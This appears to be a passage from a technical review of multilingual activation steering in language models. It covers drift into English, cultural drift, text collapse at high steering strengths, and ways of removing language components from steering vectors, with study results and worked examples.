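No published study appears to report how often a vector extracted only from English causes drift into English, by target language and steering strength, so the evidence is indirect. Many of the usual metrics would also miss this drift. A judge that scores only formality would score a casual English sentence the same as a casual Thai one, so a switch to English can count as successful steering. The refusal tests in the previous section and the target-word check by Schut and colleagues have the same problem. A direct measurement would run language identification on every sentence at each strength, including 0, and repeat the test with a native vector and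 a random vector of the same length. If the rate were higher only for the English-derived vector, that would point to an English component.

### English answers in other languages

Language identification cannot detect an answer in Greek that gives the US emergency number. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, studied this kind of cultural drift in Google's Gemma 3 12B with questions in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used one multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the right answer is the same in every language, and one of everyday culture, where it depends on the country. They removed the country names from the cultural questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

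One intervention added the average difference between English questions and their translations at layer 20 of 48, with a strength of 2. This raised general knowledge scores by 0.3 percentage points on average and lowered the cultural scores. In a version of the model already fine-tuned on translated instructions, the cultural score fell from 46.9% to 46.5%. Three fine-tuning methods that bring the languages closer together showed the same pattern, and the largest cultural loss among them was 3.4 points.

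About 40% of the cultural questions included an answer typical of the United States or the United Kingdom. As fine-tuning progressed, the model chose that answer more often for questions in other languages. Han and colleagues tracked this for fine-tuning, not for English steering alone, so it is less direct evidence that steering makes answers more American or British. The model also chose from given options, so the result is weak evidence of what it would write freely.

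Some of the local knowledge remained in the model. Han and colleagues extracted another vector by taking the activations on questions that name a country and subtracting the activations on the same questions without the name. Adding this vector to the fine-tuned model raised the cultural score from 46.9% to 48.1%. It worked best at layer 28, where it was nearly perpendicular to the English vector. Using each vector at its own best layer improved both scores and cut the share of American and British answers by up to 4 points, but the more strongly aligned models never returned to the original model's level.

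The English vector in this experiment was a language vector. A concept vector with a small English component would probably have a weaker effect, but it could add English habits along with the concept. For example, a politeness vector extracted from English pairs might make a Korean answer polite in an American way.

### Benefits of a push toward English

Steering toward English can also improve a model's results. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, trained a vector to move activations on non-English prompts toward the activations on their English versions. The better of their two methods trains the vector to make English responses more likely and responses in the other language less likely. The table gives this method's average accuracy, in percent, over ten languages.

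| Test | Aya 23 8B, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 32.6 → 38.6 | 19.6 → 22.9 |
| Cause and effect | 81.6 → 86.1 | 47.6 → 52.2 |
| Inference between sentences | 49.9 → 58.5 | 46.9 → 55.1 |
| Exam questions | 46.9 → 52.7 | 30.6 → 38.4 |
| General knowledge | 45.3 → 49.0 | 31.3 → 34.4 |

In Aya, steering beat translating the prompts into English with Google Translate on every test except general knowledge. Not all the gains are meaningful. The cause-and-effect test has two options per question, so Llama's scores of 47.6% and 52.2% are both close to what guessing would give.

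The vectors reduced performance on English prompts. Llama solved 32.0% of the school mathematics problems in English without steering, and between 24.8% and 31.6% with the vectors for other languages. The loss was generally larger for languages whose activations are less similar to English. A vector that helps with Thai prompts should therefore be switched off for English ones.

The accuracy scores do not show which language the models answered in. Training rewarded English responses, so the models may have answered some Thai or Bengali prompts in English, and a correct number in an English sentence would count as a success. This may be acceptable to a user who only needs the number, but the intervention would fail a user who wants an explanation in Thai.

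A gain in accuracy from steering toward English doesn't prove that the model needed more English. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also improved accuracy by steering from English toward the target language, in tests with three models and 19 languages. It computed the steering vector from sets of example questions and answers.

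## When the text breaks down

Steered text can also stop making sense in any language. Laurent and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a Javanese sentence about sending a text message and added an English sentiment vector at a strength of 1. The model wrote two Indonesian fragments, then "I. But I. Not. I.", and kept repeating the last two words. The output both left Javanese and collapsed into repetition, but these failures have different causes. Drift to English requires a push toward English or a weaker signal for the target language, whereas a large enough push in any of many directions can cause collapse.

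Steered text can break down even when the model is writing in English. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) added emotion vectors to small models writing English. As the strength rose from 0.5% to 5% of the activation's length, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's text rose from 29 to 1,253. Qwen2.5 1.5B also began to insert Chinese words into its English, such as one meaning "invade" under the hostility vector, so a failing model does not always turn to English. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of many behaviours, steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text.

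### Why a large vector can break text

Before each attention step and each small network, models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma rescale a token's activation to a standard length. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation h. The ratio of their lengths is

r = α|v| / |h|

After rescaling, the original activation has only this fraction of its normal size:

1 / √(1 + r²)

With r = 0.25 the fraction is 0.97, with r = 1 it is 0.71, and with r = 2.5 it is 0.37. The rest of the rescaled activation is the steering vector, which is the same at every token, so at high r the next layers receive nearly the same input at every position. This may be why collapsing models so often repeat themselves. Something similar happens without steering in Llama and Qwen models, where a few tokens have extremely large values in a few entries, and rescaling turns these tokens into almost constant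 vectors, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026).

The ratio also depends on the length of the activation, which is one reason Gemma 2 tolerated higher strengths than Llama 3.1 in the tests by Cegin and colleagues. Within one model, if Javanese activations are shorter than English ones, or vary less, a vector of the right size for English could be too large for Javanese. Laurent and colleagues propose this explanation for collapse in low-resource languages.

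### Sentiment steering in 11 languages

The study used three base models (models without instruction training): Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Gemini wrote 1,000 neutral English sentences, such as "He turned on the computer", and translated them into ten other languages. The models continued each sentence twice, once steered toward positive sentiment and once toward negative, which gave 2,000 texts per language. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment and a classifier identified the language. A text counted as a success only if both the sentiment and the language were right.

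Laurent and colleagues compared a vector from English words alone with one pooled from the word lists of all 11 languages, including English. The table gives success rates in percent, with the English vector first and the pooled vector second.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 / 94.3 | 44.5 / 45.1 | 66.4 / 65.8 |
| German | 90.7 / 90.5 | 45.4 / 46.1 | 53.8 / 53.4 |
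| Chinese | 86.8 / 86.2 | 53.4 / 48.0 | 34.3 / 33.1 |
| Japanese | 80.2 / 76.8 | 23.9 / 23.5 | 20.8 / 18.9 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 / 82.0 | 42.9 / 46.8 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Icelandic | 62.3 / 66.8 | 12.1 / 10.9 | 20.0 / 23.1 |
| Estonian | 78.0 / 77.8 | 19.2 / 23.5 | 22.1 / 25.4 |
| Basque | 54.7 / 60.7 | 9.2 / 12.2 | 19.6 / 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 / 58.9 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 / 37.9 | 10.2 / 9.8 | 4.7 / 4.2 |
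| Sundanese | 25.6 / 27.2 | 4.7 / 5.7 | 7.5 / 5.9 |

The pooled vector's largest gains were in Basque, Icelandic and Hausa with Gemma 3. In 16 of the 33 comparisons, the two vectors' success rates differed by less than one percentage point. With 2,000 texts each, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points when success rates are near 50%, and about two points when they are near 10%. The pooled vector's average advantage across the four mid-resource languages (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque) was 2.5 points in Gemma and Qwen and 1.4 in Llama. Across the three low-resource languages, it was 2.0 points in Gemma, with no reliable difference in the other two models.

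The largest reversal was in Qwen 3, where the English vector did 5.4 points better than the pooled vector in Chinese. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, which the other languages in the pool dilute. But the better vector came from English words, and the pooled list included Chinese ones, so specialisation alone does not explain the result. Their other suggestion, that the pooled vector is too short to have much effect on Chinese, fits the result better.

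The choice of layers makes small gaps harder to interpret. For each combination of model, language and vector, the table shows the best result from three settings: all layers, the half in which a classifier best detected sentiment, or the top five. Picking the best of three raises each figure a little by chance, and the two vectors often acted on different layers as a result. For example, in Basque and Icelandic, Gemma's English vector acted on half of the layers and the pooled vector on all.

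The pooled vector also did not keep Gemma's text in the right language more often. In Basque, 96.0% of texts were in the right language with the English vector and 95.2% with the pooled one, while 56.0% and 61.9% had the right sentiment. Icelandic showed the same pattern, and in Hausa the language rate was 90% with both. The gains came from sentiment, so they are not evidence that pooling reduced drift to English. A pull toward English also cannot explain why the classifier recognised fewer of Qwen's English continuations as English with the English vector (84.1%) than with the pooled one (91.6%).

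### Collapse near full strength

Laurent and colleagues applied the vectors to all layers at strengths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 in English, German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese. With the English vector, Qwen and Llama often collapsed at the higher strengths, and many of the failures at 0.75 and above were in languages other than English. The pooled vector was more stable, though Gemma was also prone to collapse at 1.0.

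The best strength for the English vector was 0.5 in all three models, the lowest value tested. The English vector may therefore have been too strong throughout the comparison, and a lower strength might have narrowed the gap. For the pooled vector, the best strength was 0.75 in Gemma and Qwen and 1.0 in Llama.

Steering all layers also makes the total change larger than a single addition at strength 1, which would already cover the distance from the average negative word to the average positive one. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so after 20 layers the activation contains up to 20 of them. This would contribute to collapse in any language.

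The text also collapsed without a language mismatch. In one early trial, with the whole English vector added to just five layers of Llama at a strength of 0.5, the model continued an English sentence about a computer with a string of capital letters and the word "Question".

### What the length figures measure

For Gemma 3, Laurent and colleagues report a length of about 5,000 for the pooled vector and about 2,000 for the "native Javanese norm". They argue that a signal 2.5 times too large pushes Javanese activations out of their normal range. However, both figures are lengths of sentiment vectors, and the 2,000 is the distance between the averages for positive and negative Javanese words. A short Javanese vector means that the model distinguishes positive from negative words only weakly, but it does not show that Javanese activations are small. The ratio also uses the pooled vector, and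 the English vector was longer still.

Measurements of activations suggest smaller differences between languages. At the middle layer of Qwen3-32B, Yoo and colleagues found mean activation lengths between 123.2 for Greek and 183.8 for Chinese, a ratio of about 1.5. Length only partly tracked a language's share of web pages. With their second extraction recipe, persona vector lengths varied more, averaging 17.5 in high-resource languages and 8.9 in low-resource ones. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a gap in activations between high-resource and other languages in Gemma-2-2B that peaked at 26% in layer 6 and shrank in deeper layers. Neither result comes from the models in the sentiment study, but a 2.5-fold mismatch in activations would be unusually large by comparison.

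The total length of a vector can also be a poor guide to its effect. When Laurent and colleagues injected only the most informative entries, the peak length in Gemma fell from over 10,000 to about 500, so these entries accounted for well under 1% of the squared length.

A few outlier entries could explain this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found single values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none above about 40 in Llama-3-8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the length of such an outlier activation stays nearly constant across the middle layers, whatever the input. The length of Qwen 3's sentiment vector was also flat from layer 6 almost to the end. Laurent and colleagues conclude that the model determines sentiment early, but outliers that do not fully cancel in the subtraction would also keep the length flat. Outliers could also raise the cosines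 between languages, which were close to 1. Nobody has tested this. Jeong found an average cosine of 0.988 between the activations of unrelated neutral sentences in Gemma 3 1B, so in such models a high cosine need not mean a shared concept.

### Size or direction

The pooled vector is shorter than the English one and points in a slightly different direction, and either difference could explain its better results. Laurent and colleagues suggest that pooling shortens the vector partly because the languages disagree about the direction. If the pooled vector v is roughly the average of the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on for each language, its length is

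|v| = average of |vᵢ| cos(vᵢ, v)

In Gemma, every reported cosine between a single-language vector and the pooled vector was at least 0.982, so differences in direction between languages can shorten the pooled vector by no more than about 2%. Almost all of the shortening must come from including languages with short vectors. Pooling therefore has the same effect on the vector's size as lowering the strength of the English vector.

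To separate the effect of a vector's length from that of its direction, they ran a controlled experiment on Gemma 3 in Hausa. They shortened the English vector to the length of the pooled one and applied it at the same strength, 0.75. They tested it in the layers and entries chosen for the English vector, then in those chosen for the pooled vector.

| Vector | Layers and entries | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and language |
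|---|---|---|---|
| English, original length | English | 60.8% | 54.6% |
| English, shortened | English | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| English, shortened | pooled | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| Pooled | pooled | 64.4% | 58.9% |

The pooled vector produced the right sentiment about three percentage points more often than either shortened English vector, and both differences were significant (p = 0.029 and 0.037). So in this case direction affects sentiment, and size does not explain the whole gap. The pooled vector's remaining advantage of 2.4 to 2.8 points on the stricter success rate was not significant.

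The control covers only one model and one language, and at these strengths about 90% of the Hausa texts were still in Hausa, so it cannot show whether the vector's size or its direction causes collapse. The formula also appears to match the lengths of the whole vectors, but the model received only selected entries from each, and the lengths of those parts may still have differed. Researchers could test the cause of collapse by shortening the English vector in the same way and repeating the sweep of strengths in Javanese, where the breakdown occurred.

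Kialy and colleagues' results show that whether the text breaks down depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. In their slang experiment, average perplexity over the nine languages was stable for pushes of up to 150 toward formal language but rose sharply for pushes above 100 toward slang. Random vectors at strengths of −150 and 150 also left the text coherent, though the researchers tested these only in English and German.

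### Measuring broken text

Laurent and colleagues did not measure fluency with perplexity or any other score, which they list as a limitation. They marked a setting as collapsed only when the output was too incoherent to judge for sentiment, so a clumsy Basque sentence with the right sentiment counts as a success. The judge was also less reliable in Javanese, where a native speaker agreed with 78% of its labels, compared with 97% in English.

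Perplexity alone can miss broken text, because it can fall when text becomes repetitive. In Jeong's tests, the perplexity of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B fell from 60.5 to 19.6 at the highest steering strength, while the model was repeating words such as "contentment". A low average can also hide a change in a few texts. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* reports that steering with settings chosen for each language raised perplexity by an average of 0.9% over 12 languages. But the model was scoring its own most likely words, which keeps perplexity close to its minimum of 1 with or without steering. Counting repeated phrases and having native speakers read a sample would catch failures that perplexity misses.

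### Scaling the strength to each language

If activations are shorter in some languages, the obvious remedy is to keep the ratio r constant instead of the strength. With the steering vector scaled to length 1, the strength for language l is

α_l = r × (mean activation length in l)

Yoo and colleagues set their steering strengths from the mean activation length in this way. The table applies the formula with r = 0.25 to their figures for Chinese and Greek, and to an invented language whose activations are 40% as long as the Chinese ones.

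| Language | Mean activation length | Ratio at a fixed strength of 46 | Strength for a ratio of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 183.8 | 0.25 | 46.0 |
| Greek | 123.2 | 0.37 | 30.8 |
| Invented language | 73.5 | 0.63 | 18.4 |

A strength tuned on Chinese would be about 50% too high for Greek, which may not matter, but 2.5 times too high for the invented language. The mean should exclude tokens with outlier activations, since a few of them can dominate it. Cegin and colleagues scale only the vector to length 1 so that a strength means the same across layers and languages, but the ratio still depends on the length of the activation.

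Whether scaling is worthwhile depends on the model and the vector. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) used a strength of 0.6 for all languages and still improved average accuracy on three multilingual tests by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, although three of nine languages got worse on one of them. Setting the strength as a fixed share of the activation's length doesn't guarantee coherent text either. When Jeong did this at 5%, Gemma 2 2B still wrote coherent text but Llama 3.2 3B broke down. Each language may also have its own breaking point, which a short sweep of strengths would find more reliably than a formula. Sterz and colleagues suggest restoring the activation's original length after steering as another safeguard.

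Changing the strength doesn't remove an English component, because it multiplies every entry of the vector by the same number. The invented joy vector from the second section was (2, 0.5, 1), with 2 for joy, 0.5 for the pull toward English and 1 for English-only wording. For a language whose activations are two thirds as long, scaling turns it into (1.33, 0.33, 0.67). The pull toward English is still a quarter of the push toward joy. If the distance to the English border also shrinks by a third, from 2 to 1.33, the text still switches to English at a strength of 4. A low strength can keep the text from switching, but it also makes the text less joyful. A vector with no English component, such as (2, 0, 0), could still make the text break down at a strength of 50.

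## Separating the concept from the language inside the vector

Removing an English component changes a vector's direction, not just its strength. Researchers could subtract the language directions, average vectors from several languages, delete individual sparse autoencoder features, or leave out the attention heads that handle language. Only averaging has been tested directly on concept vectors. The evidence for the other methods comes mainly from work on reasoning, translation and control of the output language.

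### Projecting out language directions

The simplest method needs only a language vector ℓ for English, scaled to length 1:

v' = v − (v · ℓ) ℓ

The subtraction removes the part of v that lies along ℓ. In the invented joy example, it turns (2, 0.5, 1) into (2, 0, 1), so the text stays French at any steering strength.

One direction may not be enough. The English language vector compares English with the average of all languages, but a French text turns English by moving along the direction from French to English, and v' can still have a part along that direction. A safer version removes all the language directions together. Language vectors are not perpendicular to each other, so subtracting each projection separately removes some parts twice. For example, take v = (1, 1, 3) and the language vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Separate subtraction gives (−0.84, −0.12, 3), which still has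 a language part. The correct result is (0, 0, 3), and this formula produces it:

v' = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the language directions. The formula subtracts (v · u)u from v for each column u.

*When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) finds such columns by averaging a model's activations on the same kind of problem separately for each of 11 languages. It then uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to separate what the averages share from the directions along which they differ, of which there can be at most ten.

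*ALTSTEER* (2026) applies the one-direction formula to two steering vectors. It extracts a vector for constructive answers by comparing refusals that include an explanation with bare refusals. Both sides are refusals, but their difference may still contain some refusal, so the method removes the new vector's component along the refusal vector. No published study appears to do the same with a language vector and a concept vector.

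The closest success is in speech, where *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) removes language from the representations used to detect faked recordings. This cut the error rate by up to 22% in relative terms when the training and test languages were distant. There was little room for improvement when the languages were related.

In text models, Zhao and colleagues removed the language directions from the activations themselves. This moved the activations for other languages toward the English ones, and the more they removed, the more often the model answered in English. They therefore removed the directions in the middle layers and put them back in the upper ones. On school mathematics, this combination raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 69.8% to 70.8%, and the share of answers in the question's language from 79.8% to 84.4%.

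Projecting the language component out of an activation deletes the signal that keeps a French text French, so the model can revert to English. Projecting it out of a steering vector only stops the vector from changing that signal, so the reversion is not a reason to expect the same result from cleaning the vector.

### What projection misses and what it cuts

A different result does carry over. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a language ten directions contain. It took the difference between a model's activations on a mathematics problem and on its translation, and measured how much of the difference's squared length lay along those directions. This share was lowest at the middle layers, where it was between 24% and 45% across four models. Translation also changes wording and tokenization, so the remaining share is not all language.

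They then removed the ten directions completely and trained a new classifier on what was left. It still identified which of 11 languages a problem was in with more than 99.7% accuracy. The accuracy of a classifier trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, so testing only that classifier would have suggested that most of the language information was gone. A cleaned steering vector could likewise keep English traits outside the removed directions, including the interaction term, such as wording that only English uses. The classifier result does not show that the model uses these traits when it writes.

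Removing more directions takes out more of the language component, but also more of everything else. In one layer of Qwen2.5, 100 directions captured 74% of the translation differences, compared with 48% for ten. But Punglia and colleagues found that the directions along which activations vary most, chosen without language labels, captured nearly as much as the language directions in some models. Large sets of language directions therefore overlap with directions the model uses for other purposes.

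Their generation tests also support removing only a narrow component. Without intervention, Qwen2.5-7B solved 62.8% of the problems, and 62.6% of its answers were both correct and in the problem's language. With the most accurate of the 37 settings, which removed half of the component along ten directions in the middle layers, it solved 65.8%, but only 53.8% of its answers were both correct and in the right language. Removing a single direction raised the two scores to 64.5% and 64.2%. No other setting improved the second score, and the gain was only 1.6 points.

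Projection can also damage the concept, especially one that languages build into their grammar. Japanese, for example, marks politeness in verb endings such as "-masu". Suppose the Japanese texts used to compute a language vector are mostly polite. The language vector then points partly toward politeness, say (0.6, 0.8), where the first entry is politeness and the second is Japanese. Projecting it out of a pure politeness vector (2, 0) gives (1.28, −0.96). The politeness vector loses 36% of its politeness component and now pushes away from Japanese, although it had no language component before. To avoid this, the texts used to compute the language vector should vary in politeness as much within each language as between languages.

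The choice of direction also matters because the extracted axis may not mainly represent language. This was probably true of the Hindi axis for Qwen in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, so projecting it out of a concept vector would have removed something else.

The compliance and conciseness vectors that Kang and colleagues measured were nearly perpendicular to the average language direction, so projecting out that direction would barely change them.

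### Averaging over languages

Researchers can reduce the language component by averaging, without using a language vector. They extract a vector for the same concept in several languages, scale each to the same length and take the mean. The part that all the languages share stays, while the parts specific to one language partly cancel.

Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part s and a leftover eᵢ that is specific to language i:

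vᵢ = s + eᵢ

The average over K languages is

v̄ = s + (e₁ + … + e_K) / K

If the leftovers all have length b and are perpendicular to each other, their squared lengths add up. The sum has a squared length of Kb², and dividing the sum by K divides its squared length by K². The leftover in the average therefore has a squared length of b²/K and a length of b/√K. If the shared part has length a and is perpendicular to the leftovers, the cosine between the average and the shared part is

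cos(v̄, s) = a / √(a² + b²/K)

The table shows the result for a shared part of length 2 and leftovers of length 1.5.

| Languages | Length of the leftover | Cosine with the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few languages. For the assistant axes of Yoo and colleagues, the same arithmetic gives a cosine with the shared part of about 0.89 for one language and 0.97 for an average of five.

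Real leftovers are probably not perpendicular. According to *CLaS-Bench*, the language vectors of related languages, such as Spanish, French and Italian, resemble each other closely. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) found the same grouping by family in Gemma-2-9B, along with a component common to all families. If the leftovers have a cosine of ρ with each other, the squared length in the average is

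b² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.5, five languages give a cosine of 0.86 instead of 0.95. Even an unlimited number of such languages would give only 0.88, the same as two unrelated ones. Five languages from different families should therefore work better than five Romance languages.

If English is one of the K languages averaged, 1/K of the English-specific part stays in the average, and leaving English out removes it. Averaging can also remove something useful. For example, the Chinese assistant's rule-following side would mostly disappear from an average over many languages, but it may be part of how that assistant should behave in Chinese. In the sentiment study, pooling word lists from 11 languages gave only small gains over English words alone.

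### Figurative language in six languages

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested averaging on figurative language. This is a difficult test because idioms and metaphors often depend on a particular language. They built vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, except for sarcasm in Spanish and German, where they had no suitable data. Each vector was the average activation on up to 500 figurative texts minus the average on the same number of literal image captions in the same language. They scaled each vector to the typical length of the model's activations and added it at one layer, only to the prompt tokens.

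Four models continued an image caption from prompts that did not mention style. A language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, then judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 93.5% of the 800 texts checked.

Liu and colleagues first used a vector from one language to steer text in another. The share of texts with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 combinations of model, category and language pair. It rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in 6. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and only 1.0 for sarcasm.

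English was not an especially good source, unlike in the topic-word experiment of Schut and colleagues. Over the three categories available in all six languages, English vectors gave the smallest average gain in Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3 8B and the second smallest in Qwen3-8B, where they gave 7.2 points compared with 22.6 for Bengali vectors. Part of this gap arises because each source's average leaves out its own language. The Bengali average excludes Bengali text, which hardly responded to steering in Qwen3-8B, while the English average excludes English text, which responded most.

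To find out what the languages share, Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the *other* languages for each target language. They then took the native vector and removed its part along this average:

residual = v − (v · m) m

Here m is the average of the other languages' vectors, scaled to length 1. The formula is the same as for projecting out language, but it removes the shared part and keeps the language-specific part. They scaled the residual back to full length before steering with it. If the native vector has a cosine of 0.8 with m, the residual is 0.6 times as long as the native vector, and rescaling makes it 1.67 times as strong as it was inside that vector. The table shows the percentage of texts with the intended figure in Qwen3-8B.

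| Language of the text | No steering | Native vector | Average of other languages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

Across all four models, the average of the other languages beat the native vector in 15 of 24 such rows. For individual categories, it was better in 42 cases, worse in 42 and equal in 4, so the two are about equally good. Averaging the vectors clearly helped. In 23 of the 24 rows, the average vector produced more figurative text than its component vectors did on average when Liu and colleagues applied them one at a time, as expected if averaging cancels the leftovers.

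The residual was weaker than the native vector in all 24 rows. For English text, it beat unsteered generation only in Qwen3-32B, by 0.8 points. The average of the other five languages' vectors, which included nothing from English texts, produced more figurative English than the English vector in all four models. The English-specific part of the figurative vector therefore seems to contribute little, even when the model writes English.

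The residual had a clear effect in both Chinese and Italian. In Chinese, it produced the intended figure of speech in 24.2% of the Qwen3-8B texts, compared with 28.0% for the native vector and 14.7% without steering. In Italian, the residual raised the rate of metaphor by 48.0 points, while the average of the other languages raised it by 27.8, so using only the shared part would lose much of the effect.

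### Genre in the shared part

Averaging vectors from different languages cancels only what differs between those languages. Liu and colleagues used image captions as the literal side in every language, so the differences between captions and tweets or other figurative sources are likely to remain in the average. These differences may even make the vectors from different languages look more alike.

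One of their controls suggests that this matters. For English and Chinese text, they replaced the average vector for the intended category with an average over the other categories in the same source languages. Without steering, 16.1% of the texts contained the intended figure. The vector for the intended category raised this to 25.3%, and the replacement raised it to 22.8%, almost three quarters of the gain. In Llama and Ministral, the two vectors had nearly the same effect. The four categories may share a general figurative direction, but a vector that only made the text less like a caption could have a similar effect.

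More closely matched pairs give better evidence for metaphor. Liu and colleagues generated 50 pairs each in English and Chinese with the same meaning on both sides, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". In Qwen3-8B, the English vector from these pairs raised metaphor in Chinese text from 49% to 83%, compared with 77% for the English vector based on captions. So metaphor transfer does not depend on captions, at least in this model and language pair. Results were less consistent when the literal texts came from the same sources as the figurative ones. In Qwen3-8B, this change raised the gain for irony from 2.3 to 13.5 points but turned a 5.8-point gain for metaphor into a 1.8-point loss.

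Steering with vectors from other languages also raised the share of Qwen3-8B outputs with low coherence from 1.5% to 20.9%. Text steered with the average vector was slightly more coherent than text steered with the native vector in three of the four models, and equally coherent in Ministral. These scores measure only the figure of speech and coherence, so they don't show whether averaging reduces drift to English.

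### Dropping language features

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer cut, because it splits an activation into many small pieces:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Averaging over the two sides of a contrast pair and subtracting cancels b, so the steering vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the difference in its average activation. Removing the English features from the vector is then a subtraction:

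v' = v − Σ (f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻) dⱼ

Here f̄ⱼ⁺ is the average activation of feature j on texts with the concept, and f̄ⱼ⁻ is its average on texts without it. The sum covers only the features identified as English. Subtracting it from v, rather than from the autoencoder's approximation of v, keeps the part of v that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

In the joy example, suppose one feature represents English and another represents English-only wording. The English feature averages 2.5 on the joyful texts and 2 on the neutral ones, and the wording feature averages 1 and 0. Subtracting both features' contributions from the steering vector turns (2, 0.5, 1) into (2, 0, 0), the same as the native French vector. This removes the wording component, which projection could not do, but only if the autoencoder has a separate feature for it and somebody finds that feature.

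Researchers have found language-specific features in several ways:

- Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, subtract a feature's average activation in nine other languages from its average in one language and take the features with the largest difference.
- Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, count how often a feature is active in each of 15 languages. They keep features that are active in at least 98% of the examples in one language and less than half as often in any other. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers.
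- Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, need text in only one language. They keep the features that are active on every sentence and discard those that are also active on random strings of tokens.

Most features that are always active on text in one language, such as German, respond to punctuation, spacing and other things that all languages have, so deleting every feature that is active on English text would remove far more than English. *LangFIR* filters out these shared features. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left fewer than five features per language, and that number stabilized once around 100 sentences were used. Without the filter, steering toward a language succeeded about 18 times less often.

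Deng and colleagues found that, for most languages, deleting the language's two strongest features from the activations made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and barely worse in others. Related languages are harder to separate. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second strongest French feature was also one of the two strongest Spanish features.

English, the language of the contrast pairs, is the exception. Wong and colleagues found fewer specific features for English than for other languages, and the strongest was almost inactive. When they deleted the English features, the model's predictions on English text hardly changed in most layers. They suggest that English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features. Deng and colleagues excluded English from most of their analysis because it behaves differently from other languages.

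Andrylie and colleagues did find English features, but removing them could cause a different problem. One is automatically described as covering conversational fragments, idioms and filler words, and another as covering formal or factual writing. Dropping the conversational feature from an informality vector extracted from English pairs might remove some of the informality along with the English.

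The autoencoder's training data may contribute to the difficulty. *Multilingual Steering by Design* trained otherwise identical autoencoders, some on English text and others on text in many languages. The multilingual ones gave better control of the output language and better text in Gemma-2-9B, with smaller gains in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that an autoencoder trained only on English devotes its features to patterns common in English and represents differences between languages poorly.

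No one has directly tested removing English features from an English-derived concept vector, but related filters have been tested. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses an autoencoder to remove dataset noise from concept vectors and reports higher steering success, though it does not target language. Steering with the reasoning features that Song and colleagues filtered caused almost no language drift, but with the three-language slang features of Kialy and colleagues, about 10% of completions switched language.

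### Splitting by attention head

Because every step in a model adds its result to the residual stream, a steering vector is also an exact sum over the parts of the model that came before it:

v = Σ (mean(oₖ | concept) − mean(oₖ | no concept))

Here oₖ is what part k adds to the residual stream, and the parts are the attention heads, the MLPs and the token embedding. If some heads contribute mainly to the language component, a researcher could leave out their terms.

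Lasnier and colleagues showed that such heads exist for translation, and that the heads for language and meaning are mostly different. They built separate vectors from the two groups by averaging each head's output over prompts with five example translations. When they gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no instruction to translate it, adding the vectors of about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the meaning heads produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction, but adding vectors from only one group did not.

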